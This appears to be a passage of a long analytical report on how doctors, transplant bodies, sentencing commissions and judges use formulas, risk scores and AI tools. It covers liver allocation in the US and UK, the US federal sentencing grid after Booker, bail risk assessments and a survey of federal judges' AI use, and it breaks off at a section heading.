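In recent trials, doctors with AI usually do better than doctors without it. The largest is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, and generally only scans with the top score went to two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. In 2026 Gommers and colleagues reported on cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that radiologists missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be chance, but the results are clear evidence that the lighter workload had not made screening worse.

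Language models help with less standardized work. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage each patient, for example whether to order another test. Doctors who could use GPT-4, a model now several generations old, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied almost 40,000 visits to Nairobi clinics where some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Reviewers found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among those clinicians. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards, so the benefit to their health is less certain.

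If the aim is an accurate diagnosis or prognosis for the current patient, then, the case for keeping unaided judgment is weak. A hospital may still want doctors who can work when the software fails, and endoscopists in Poland who were used to AI found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it.

Better detection also doesn't remove the need for value judgments. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, and if screening finds one, she has surgery she didn't need. A health service has to decide how many such operations are acceptable for each death that screening prevents, which is the same sort of choice as setting F and M for a court's threshold.

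### Oregon's first list

In the late 1980s, Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more of its residents. It could afford this only by covering fewer treatments. The legislature set up a commission of health professionals and members of the public to rank treatments by priority, and planned to fund the list from the top down until the money ran out.

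The commission's first ranking, in 1990, covered more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments. A computer divided the cost of each treatment by its benefit. Benefit meant the improvement in a patient's quality of life, on a scale where 0 was death and 1 was full health, multiplied by the number of years it would last. In a telephone survey for the commission, about 1,000 Oregonians rated how bad different symptoms were.

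*Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (Hadorn, 1991) reports how the formula ranked two treatments. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal if untreated, had a benefit of 0.71 for 48 years and cost $4,015. Capping a damaged tooth had a benefit of 0.08 for four years and cost about $38. Both came to roughly $118 per year of full health, and the tooth cap ranked one place higher.

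The arithmetic was consistent. For the price of one operation, the state could cap about 105 teeth, and the combined benefit came out about equal to saving one woman's life. Adding benefits this way assumes that small benefits to many people can outweigh a death. People in the telephone survey had rated how bad each symptom was, but they had not been asked whether they accepted that assumption. The commission introduced it when it took the seemingly technical step of dividing cost by total benefit.

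The commissioners noticed this when they read the list, and they rejected it. They sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by importance, with treatments that save lives and restore health near the top. Then they moved individual items by hand where the order still looked wrong. Their 1991 list had 709 items, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

It is less clear that the commission was right. The physician David Eddy argued at the time that poor data and overly broad categories caused many of the strange rankings. If so, better figures might have fixed the formula. Hadorn thought the problem went deeper and pointed to the "rule of rescue", people's sense of a duty to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. A utilitarian could reply that this is a bias toward dramatic cases, and that 105 people with toothache also matter. Moving items by hand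 was also risky, since another commission might have moved different ones. Oregon shows only that a public body could look at a formula's results and reject them for reasons it could state.

The commissioners also missed that the survey ratings might discriminate against disabled people, and the federal government turned down Oregon's plan for that reason in 1992. If healthy people rate life in a wheelchair as poor, then saving a wheelchair user's life counts as a smaller benefit. Oregon stopped using the ratings, and the plan began in 1994.

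### Exceptions to the MELD score

Any method of allocating donor livers has to rank patients, because a liver that goes to one cannot go to another. Since 2002 the United States has ranked most adults by their score on the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD. The original version combined three blood measurements: creatinine, bilirubin and how quickly the blood clots. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* describes the score as a strong indicator of who will die on the waiting list, but one that does not account for how long a patient would live after the transplant.

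MELD rests on the value judgment that the sickest patient should come first. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets American allocation policy, and its *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS* defines medical urgency as the risk of death within three months on the waiting list. A patient who is likely to die this month therefore outranks one who can wait a year but would gain far more from the liver. This priority was set openly, though people can reasonably disagree with it.

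This definition of urgency does not suit every patient. Someone with a small liver tumor may have fairly normal blood results and a low score. She is unlikely to die within three months, but in that time the cancer may spread too far for a transplant to cure her. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* lists cancer, inflamed bile ducts and metabolic disorders among the conditions in which a patient can need a transplant despite a low score.

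American doctors can ask for an exception to a liver patient's transplant score. OPTN's *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* explains that if a transplant program thinks the score understates a patient's urgency, it can request a higher one, and a national review board approves or denies the request with the help of written guidance. So the score is authoritative, but the board still has to consider a doctor's argument that it is wrong about a particular patient.

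The exceptions were sometimes too generous, and they were granted inconsistently. Cancer patients initially received so many extra points that they got livers much faster than other patients. Policymakers reduced the points, capped them and added a six-month delay. Yet *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* found that patients with this cancer, the most common kind that starts in the liver, still had shorter waits, more transplants and fewer deaths than other patients. The doctors' correction to the formula had gone too far, and statistics were needed to measure by how much. Until 2019, regional boards also judged exception requests by different standards, so the decision could depend on where the patient lived.

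Some of the board's work may now become automatic. In June 2025, members of its subcommittee discussed automatic approval for diagnoses that the board nearly always approves, such as cancers that treatment has already cleared (minutes, OPTN 2025). By August, the committee above it was considering redesigning the whole system of cancer exceptions (OPTN 2025). The people writing the new rules would have years of the board's individual decisions to learn from.

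Another flaw in MELD was harder to see in a single case. The score depends partly on creatinine, which muscles produce. Women have less muscle on average, so their scores made them look healthier than equally ill men. Researchers found the pattern by comparing large numbers of patients, and in 2023 the United States adopted a version of MELD that adds points for women.

### Britain's five-year horizon

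British transplant centers used to choose among their own patients, and generally gave a liver to the sickest one whose blood group and size matched. Before this changed, planners simulated national allocation by need, by utility and by benefit, meaning the years of life a transplant adds. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in the simulations, allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life. Britain chose benefit, and in March 2018 began offering most livers from brain-dead donors to the patient in the country with the highest Transplant Benefit Score.

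The score uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor to predict two survival curves, one with the transplant and one without. The patient's score is the area between the curves over five years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme.

Suppose a woman of 30 would live for two years without a transplant and 40 years with one, while a man of 65 would live for six months without it and 12 years with it. Over a lifetime, the transplant would give her 38 more years and him 11.5. But if the calculation counts only the first five years, she gains three years and he gains 4.5, so he gets the liver.

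Something similar happens with real patients. For people like those at Scotland's transplant unit, the score predicts that, without a transplant, a typical patient aged 60 or over will survive 263 days of the next five years and one aged 25 to 49 will survive 861 days. With a transplant, the predictions are almost the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. The older group's typical score is therefore nearly twice as high, even though earlier measures of severity rate the two groups as equally ill.

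In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute the five-year limit to convenience, because the developers had only five years of data readily available. A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would undervalue younger patients' lives. Britain had chosen to allocate livers by benefit rather than need, but Narayanan and colleagues point out that the limit largely defeats the purpose of the score. About 85 percent of recipients survive five years, so predicted survival after a transplant hardly varies, and the ranking mostly reflects who would die soonest without one, which brings it close to a ranking by need.

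The effect on waiting times was large. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

One serious defense of the scheme is that a patient who can survive for two years may get another liver later, whereas someone with nine months left probably won't. A longer horizon might also help young people less than critics expect. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* followed patients for longer and found that a transplant added 6.4 years for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 4.9 for those under 30. Its method also stops counting at a fixed point, so it still understates what the youngest gain. But it suggests that a longer horizon would remove much of older patients' advantage without necessarily putting the young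 first. Putting the young first would require someone to decide that a year of life matters more to a person who has lived fewer years.

The score also wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through it. The developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, so nobody could spot the error by reading either model alone. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues argued for more transparency. NHS Blood and Transplant had updated the model in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

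Doctors had little power to correct the score for a particular patient. Narayanan and colleagues recount a 2023 *Financial Times* report about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She learned of the algorithm by accident and found that her doctors knew very little about it, could not override it and had nowhere to appeal. Health officials repeatedly told her that she would not understand it. She worked out how it treated younger people by entering numbers into a web calculator built by a surgeon's research team.

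Waiting-list deaths fell in the scheme's first two years, and NHS Blood and Transplant has said that the scheme saves lives, but the later figures are less impressive. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since it began, the figure has varied between 6 and 12 percent, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025). The pandemic may account for some of the variation. Britain also moved from local to national allocation at the same time, and that change, rather than the score, may explain the lower figures.

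An official review has now proposed replacing much of this. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response by a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease, describes the draft recommendations of September 2025. They include a simpler score based on need that takes some account of quality of life, no unadjusted use of age, extra points for certain diagnoses, a public calculator and an immediate right of appeal. This would bring Britain closer to the American system. The review was complete by the end of 2025, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the critical letter to *The Lancet*, as a leader of the work to implement it. Patients have some reason to be wary of delays, since PSC Support complains that earlier changes to the scheme had not been made more than five years after experts agreed on them.

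Narayanan and colleagues conclude more broadly that automation favors utilitarian ethics, because years of life are easy to add up and moral ideas such as who deserves what are not. The argument has some merit, but MELD is also a formula, and it puts the sickest patients first even when another patient would gain more. Formulas favor whatever an institution can measure, and the risk of dying soon is as measurable as years gained.

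### Noticing a bad result and changing it

Oregon's commissioners caught their problem before the list took effect, largely because anyone could see that a tooth cap should not outrank an operation that saves a woman's life. A British surgeon who received an offer for a 62-year-old saw no such obvious error, because the offer was sensible for that patient. The unfairness appeared only when someone compared hundreds of offers or tested the score on imaginary patients of different ages. An institution whose doctors have excellent judgment can therefore still miss a bad value choice if they see only one case at a time.

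Authority mattered at least as much. The commissioners could throw out their own list, while the patients who objected to the five-year limit in 2015 could only submit comments. When those in charge act, a value choice can change quickly. After doctors and families protested, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on December 2, 2026 that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). Children had been waiting five times longer than adults.

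None of these cases shows that doctors lost the ability to make such choices. In Britain they never stopped making them, because hospitals still decide who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. These livers were used in about a quarter of the transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, and PSC Support says some doctors used them to help patients who were still waiting because of their scores.

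## Sentencing grids, risk scores and judges' discretion

Erosion of judgment becomes visible only when an institution no longer has to follow its formula, and few institutions reach that point. The Army engineers kept their benefit-cost ratio, and American hospitals still rank liver patients by MELD. Federal sentencing in the United States comes closer to providing a test. From 1987 a grid largely fixed the sentences judges could impose, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made the grid advisory. If 18 years of following it had destroyed judges' ability to decide sentences for themselves, the damage should have shown up after 2005. The test is imperfect because judges must still work out the sentencing range the grid gives before they can reject it.

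### How the grid worked

Before 1987, federal judges could usually impose any sentence up to a high legal maximum. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites a 1974 study of federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, in which one judge would have given a defendant 3 years in prison and another would have given the same defendant 20. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, called judges' sentencing power "terrifying and intolerable". In 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that would reduce differences in how judges sentenced similar cases.

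The Commission's grid has 43 rows for the seriousness of the offense and 6 columns for the offender's criminal record. A man who robs a bank of a few thousand dollars without a weapon starts at level 20 for robbery and gets 2 more levels because he robbed a bank. If he promptly pleads guilty, he can lose 3, which leaves him at level 19. The range at that level is 30 to 37 months if he has no criminal record, and 63 to 78 months if his record is long enough to put him in the sixth column. The judge could choose any sentence within the range, but could go outside it only for a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered.

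Most of the weighing had therefore moved to the Commission. Nancy Gertner, a federal judge in Massachusetts under the grid, thinks the Commission did it badly. She writes in *Apprendi/Booker and Anemic Appellate Review* (2021) that it calculated average past sentences and then increased them, without studying what the sentences achieved. The grid measured a drug offense mainly by the quantity of drugs, regardless of whether the dealer wanted money for a sports car or for his children's school supplies. A judge could reduce a sentence for "extraordinary" family circumstances, but the Commission never defined ordinary ones.

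Prosecutors gained some of the judges' power too. If the charge largely determines the row of the grid, the prosecutor, who chooses the charge, strongly influences the sentence. Prosecutors could also charge an offense with a mandatory minimum, which Congress sets by statute and which binds the judge regardless of the grid.

The grid made judges' sentences more alike. Yang cites research on 25 cities that found the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17 percent in 1986 and 1987 to 11 percent in the following years.

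### What judges did when the grid became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were deciding facts that determined how long a sentence could be. To fix this, the Court made the guidelines advisory. Two more decisions in 2007 limited how closely appeals courts could examine sentences outside the range and allowed judges to reject the guidelines because they disagreed with the Commission's policy.

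Yang matched more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges. Many courthouses assign cases at random, so if one judge gives longer sentences than her colleagues over hundreds of cases, the defendants are probably not the reason. Before *Booker*, a defendant received an extra 2.6 months if his judge was one standard deviation harsher than average, which means harsher than roughly five out of six colleagues. After the 2007 decisions, that difference doubled to 5.3 months. Yang attributes part of the increase to prosecutors' use of mandatory minimums, but judges were clearly no longer all following the same sentencing table.

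Average sentences hardly changed, though. Mark Bennett, then a federal judge in Iowa, wrote in 2014 that judges' extra discretion had "little to no impact" on them. He attributed this to anchoring, since judges still see the grid's range before they choose a sentence. The Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Judicial Discretion Lit Review* quotes his argument, which is compatible with Yang's. If two judges would both have given 50 months under the mandatory grid, and now one gives 45 and the other 55, their sentences differ more but the average is still 50.

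Gertner gives other reasons why many judges stayed close to the grid. They believed the Commission had expertise and had considered everything relevant. After 20 years of long sentences, they tended to ask how much time a defendant should serve rather than whether he should go to prison at all. A judge who calculated the range correctly and stayed within it could also finish quickly and avoid criticism, while a miscalculation was likely to lead to reversal on appeal. Gertner describes "Guidelines judges" who say they have discretion but almost never use it. She disliked the guidelines long before *Booker*, so she may be too quick to assume that a judge who followed them had not thought about it.

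### How often judges follow the grid now

Judges imposed a sentence within the guideline range in 51.5 percent of cases in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. In 31.2 percent they used a "variance", going outside the range based on the general purposes of sentencing that Congress listed. Most of the rest were "departures", which judges made on grounds that the Commission's manual gave.

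These totals depend heavily on immigration cases, which were 38 percent of the caseload and usually ended within the range.

| Type of case | Cases | Within range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66,036 | 51.5% | 31.2% |
| Immigration | 24,927 | 69.8% | 14.2% |
| All except immigration | 41,109 | 40.3% | 41.4% |
| Firearms | 8,035 | 50.0% | 41.1% |
| Drug trafficking | 16,212 | 29.0% | 43.2% |
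| Child pornography | 1,432 | 37.8% | 57.1% |

Outside immigration cases, variances were slightly more common than sentences within the range. The case mix also makes trends hard to interpret. The share of sentences within the range rose from 41.9 percent in 2022 to 51.5 percent in 2025, while variances barely fell, from 32.2 to 31.2 percent. A larger share of immigration cases could have produced much of the rise without any judge following the grid more closely.

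Prosecutors also support many of the sentences outside the range. In about a quarter of all cases, they proposed or agreed to a sentence below it, often because the defendant had helped them or had pleaded guilty under a fast-track program. Judges went below the range without their support in 18.6 percent of cases. That is a better measure of how often judges reject the grid as too harsh, though it misses cases in which the judge would have gone lower even without the prosecutor's support.

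On November 1, 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission removed most departures from its manual. Until then, a judge had to calculate the range, consider the manual's grounds for departing from it, and then consider Congress's general purposes. The Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that judges had relied less and less on the second step. Gertner had noticed the same habit among judges, who had no reason to argue about what "extraordinary family circumstances" meant when they could simply vary from the range based on those general purposes. The change simplifies the process and leaves more of the reasoning to the judge, but a new judge deciding when a defendant's sick child should affect the sentence will find less guidance in the manual.

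### Lost ability, learned norm or agreement

Judges might still follow the grid because they have lost the ability to set a sentence without it, because they have learned that good judges follow it, or because they think the sentences it recommends are right.

The legal scholar Sonja Starr and the economist Marit Rehavi found that rates of departure from the guidelines "immediately and dramatically spiked" after *Booker*, according to the review by the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission. If judges had lost the ability to judge sentences for themselves, they should have been slower to use their new freedom. By 2005 many had never sentenced anyone without a binding grid, but they could still decide that the range it gave was wrong.

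Evaluative capacity also includes explaining and revising the sentence chosen, and the record there is worse. Gertner complains that judges who vary from the guidelines often just list the factors in the statute and add a perfunctory explanation, so nobody else could apply their reasoning to another case. Appeals courts in Canada and Australia have developed principles for sentencing, but American ones mostly haven't. Gertner also says that judges were already in the habit of not explaining sentences before the guidelines. If they rarely gave good reasons in 1980, the poor reasons they gave in 2010 are no evidence of decline. The guidelines may instead have prevented the skill from developing, but that is harder to prove.

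The best evidence for a learned norm comes from judges who started at different times. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, found that Black defendants' sentences rose by 2 months relative to white defendants' after *Booker*, and that the racial gap was larger among judges appointed after the decision. Yang infers that judges appointed earlier had grown accustomed to the guidelines and kept following them after they became optional. The newer judges also had less experience and were all appointed in the same few years, so the difference may have other causes. Sentencing data also can't distinguish a judge who follows the grid out of habit from one who would not know what to do without it, but the immediate rise in departures after *Booker* makes habit the more likely explanation.

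If Yang is right, judges who had never worked under a binding grid had a larger racial gap in their sentences than judges who had. That complicates the case for giving judges more discretion, because it suggests they can use their own judgment more often but less well.

Other researchers dispute that *Booker* widened the gap. Starr and Rehavi compared Black and white people arrested for similar conduct and found that the difference in their sentences was, if anything, slightly smaller at the end of 2009 than just before the decision. They trace much of the gap to prosecutors' decisions to bring charges with mandatory minimums. Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach found that racial disparities were generally lower in periods when judges had more freedom, and they too blame mandatory minimums for the later increase. Jeffery Ulmer and colleagues found slightly smaller racial differences in sentence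 length after *Booker* than before Congress tightened the rules in 2003. Slow turnover among judges could explain why a study of the months after *Booker* would miss the effect Yang found, but not why Starr and Rehavi saw no increase by 2009. The results probably differ because the researchers made different choices about which defendants to treat as comparable and how to account for prosecutors' decisions.

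Many judges may simply agree with the grid, at least for some crimes. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75 percent of district judges said that advisory guidelines, which they are free to reject, served the purposes of sentencing best, and only 3 percent preferred the old mandatory system. The table above suggests that judges reject the grid selectively, since variances are four times as common for child pornography as for immigration offenses. Prosecutors' requests account for some of the variances, but judges who followed the grid without thinking would have no reason to treat the two so differently. A judge may also make a value judgment to follow a range she considers a little too high, because she wants defendants in similar cases to get similar sentences.

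Agreement can't be the whole explanation, though. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. When the recommendation was too high or too low, the actual sentence tended to shift in the same direction. Judges who followed the guidelines only because they agreed with them should have noticed that something was wrong.

This evidence gives little support to the idea that judges lost the ability to disagree with the grid. It fits better with judges following the grid out of a habit that incentives sustained, while disagreeing with its sentences for particular crimes.

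### Kentucky's recommendations and the fear of blame

Risk scores raise a similar question at bail hearings, where a judge may have only a few minutes to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. If she releases someone who then commits a serious crime, newspapers may print her name.

Pretrial officers in Kentucky gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, mostly for his criminal record, and could tell the judge over the phone whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law left the score unchanged but recommended that judges not require money for the release of low- and moderate-risk defendants. This makes it possible to study the recommendation separately from the score. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so they can serve as a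 comparison group.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change. Decisions not to require money rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that increase might have come from the score, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributes an increase of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation, for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with only minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could easily have identified as low-risk without a formula.

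So the recommendation changed decisions while giving the judges little new information. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on her own initiative takes all the blame if he commits a crime, whereas one who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature. Albright notes that some New York judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Conversely, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after his office sought low bail for a man who went on to kill, and critics pointed out that the request was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

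A judge who fears blame adds the damage to her own career to M, the loss from releasing someone who does harm, which lowers the threshold F/(F + M). She will then detain people she would have released if she had weighed only the public interest. If the recommendation to release removes that fear, it may bring her decisions closer to a sound value judgment, even though she is deferring more. The effect would reverse if a state recommended detention, since a judge who released someone anyway would be more exposed to blame than before.

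Judges may also have changed their decisions out of respect for the law, because they thought an elected legislature has the right to decide how much risk the public should accept. This motive is hard to distinguish from fear of criticism in Albright's data. The difference matters because a judge who accepts the legislature's authority has thought about who should make the trade-off.

The legislature made a value judgment when it chose which defendants to recommend for release without money bail, because the risk formula was the same wherever it set the cutoff. Judges had been releasing only 32 percent of defendants without requiring money. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching that practice would have applied to people with fewer than 4 points. The legislature set the cutoff at fewer than 14, which covered the roughly 90 percent of defendants rated low or moderate risk.

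### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Virginia began giving judges risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, including one meant to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges paid attention to this score. Defendants who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to prison received sentences about 23 percent shorter than those who scored just above the cutoff. But judges still sent more than half of the people with that recommendation to jail or prison.

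Judges departed from the score most systematically when sentencing young defendants. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy, because a 19-year-old seems less responsible for his actions than a 40-year-old. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed every recommendation, defendants under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points.

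A prediction of reoffending doesn't measure how much responsibility a 19-year-old bears. The Virginia judges continued to weigh defendants' youth, which the score treated only as a sign of higher risk. This is strong evidence against the premise that institutions stop exercising judgment on whatever their numbers cover. The judges' use of the score also seems to have declined over time, whereas it should have grown if reliance on a number always leads to more reliance.

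Judges' sentences changed, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Simulations in the 2024 version of their study suggest that following the recommendations strictly would have meant less imprisonment overall, but longer sentences for young defendants. The discretion that let judges protect teenagers also let them be lenient more often to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

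Virginia's results for sex offenders again suggest that blame matters. The state gave them a separate score that could only extend the recommended range upwards, yet their sentences became shorter on average. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have let judges be lenient with less risk of blame. Stevenson and Doleac call this explanation the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a convicted murderer who committed further violent crimes while on leave from prison and became the subject of attack advertisements in the 1988 presidential election.

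### Do overrides make decisions worse?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. NBER's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that the judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

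Simply comparing a judge with an algorithm would be unfair to a lenient judge. If she releases 90 percent of defendants and the algorithm would release 70 percent, more of hers will miss court or commit crimes, even if she predicts perfectly. Angelova and colleagues therefore asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. They had to estimate part of the answer, because nobody knows what a detained person would have done. The estimate relies on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, which meant that the defendants strict judges detained resembled some of those lenient judges released.

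About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. On average, defendants missed court or were arrested again 2.4 percentage points more often than they would have if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The good and bad judges had similar politics and years of experience, but the good ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the good judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, none of which the algorithm considered. The bad judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted after hearing that a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, and became less likely to release people in unrelated cases, including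 low-risk defendants.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reflected better on the judge. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests in which chance determined whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. A formula turned its scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 6 percentage points but did not significantly improve decisions. With or without seeing it, the judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases. Compared with the judge's decisions, the recommendations would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

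This result depends on values too. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated which system someone should prefer for different ratios of F to M, where F is now how bad it is to demand cash bail needlessly and M is how bad it is when someone released without it commits a new crime. If F is at least 1.78 times M, the judge alone is better than the tool alone. Below that, the data do not clearly favor either. Court B in the earlier example, which considered needless detention five times as bad as a missed crime, should keep its judge. Court A, which considered it half as bad, would learn little from the trial.

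The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they compared only how well the judge and the algorithm ranked defendants. In Dane County, the tool was also harsher than the judge. People chose the score above which it recommends cash bail, and a higher threshold might have made the same scores look much better. The Dane County results are also interim and come from one county, so they cannot show that judges generally outperform such tools.

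### Is accuracy a fair test of an override?

Comparing a judge and an algorithm at the same release rate removes the value judgment about how many people to release, but not those about whom to release. Suppose each would release 80 of the same 100 defendants, and they disagree about only two. The algorithm would release a 45-year-old man with a 25 percent risk of failure. The judge would instead release a 19-year-old with a 40 percent risk, because she thinks jail would do him more harm. Her expected number of failures would be higher by 0.15, so she would count as worse at predicting even though she knew both risks exactly.

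Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies made this mistake and overestimated how badly judges predict. Angelova and colleagues have two good replies. The law in their city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so a judge who was lenient to young defendants for other reasons had an aim the law didn't allow. The results were also similar when they separated defendants by age, race, education and type of charge. If judges had done worse only because they favored the young, the difference should have largely disappeared among defendants of the same age.

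Some of the judges' behavior is also hard to attribute to a respectable value. Suppose a judge detains a shoplifter on Tuesday because a different man committed a robbery on Monday. The robbery gives her almost no new information about the shoplifter. If she thought releasing people had always been too risky, she should have been just as strict the week before.

Accuracy is therefore a reasonable test of bail overrides where the law sets a single aim, although it cannot be used to assess a judge who thinks the aim is wrong. It is a poor test for sentencing, because judges must by law consider blame and fairness as well as future crime. A better test would be to ask judges for the reason behind each override and then check whether they apply it consistently. Mercy for young defendants would be an acceptable reason, but Virginia's judges would do less well on consistency, since they were more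 lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with high scores. A two-word explanation over the phone, as in Kentucky, would make this check nearly impossible.

### Judges and language models

A judge who uses a grid or risk score still writes the reasons for the decision, but a language model can write those too. So far, few American federal judges say they use one for this. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 judges, of whom 112 replied. Of those who replied, more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30 percent. Only 4.5 percent used AI to inform decisions, and 1.8 percent, or two judges, used it to make them. The same share used it to draft orders,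 opinions or other documents filed in cases.

The true figures could be higher. Judges who rely heavily on AI may not want to say so, and some respondents did not know whether their clerks used it. Fifteen judges said they did not use AI in their work but reported elsewhere in the survey that they used specific AI tools at least rarely. Judges may also not think of research as informing a decision, even though a tool that finds five cases for one side and one for the other has already influenced the argument.

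Several judges worried about losing skills, but the problems made public so far concern facts. One judge reported that a clerk had asked an AI tool for a memo as an experiment, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited did not exist. In 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained invented quotations. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that supporters of the technology consider bans an overreaction, because AI could reduce backlogs in courts short of judges and staff. Anyone with a legal database can discover that a case is fake, but it would be much harder to notice that a judge had adopted a model's weighting of a defendant's remorse.

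Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested how a language model handles a consideration of that kind. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case was based on a real trial of a general accused of assisting war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. In some versions the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in others he mocked the court. The versions also differed in whether the most relevant earlier ruling supported his conviction. Of these two differences, only the ruling should have mattered legally.

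The judges tended to give the earlier ruling less weight than the law required and were more likely to side with the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the ruling and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in another version of the experiment. Several other models mostly did the same. The experiment used one unusual case, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the results are more useful for thinking about this report's question than for predicting what current systems would do.

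Posner and Saran do not conclude that the model was the better judge. Someone who wants courts to apply the law as written should prefer the model, and might add that the judges could easily have sympathized with people who resembled them. But if experienced judges are right to resist a rule when it produces an unjust result, it matters whether these judges had seen an injustice or just liked the defendant. The experiment recorded their decisions but did not test whether their sympathy was deserved, so it could not settle this. In a real court, a judge who rules for a remorseful general has to publish an opinion, and opposing lawyers can attack its reasoning on appeal.

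## Deferring to a score and losing the skill to judge without it

Suppose a judge drafts every opinion with a language model and nearly always adopts its conclusion. She is deferring to the model, but nobody can tell from her opinions whether she could still decide a case well alone. Somebody would have to observe her deciding cases without the model to find out.

Deferring to a score and losing the skill to judge without it can each happen without the other. A hurried caseworker may follow a risk score all week and still judge well when the software fails. Another may dispute the score every time, yet not know where to start on a file without one.

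### Following a tool when it is wrong

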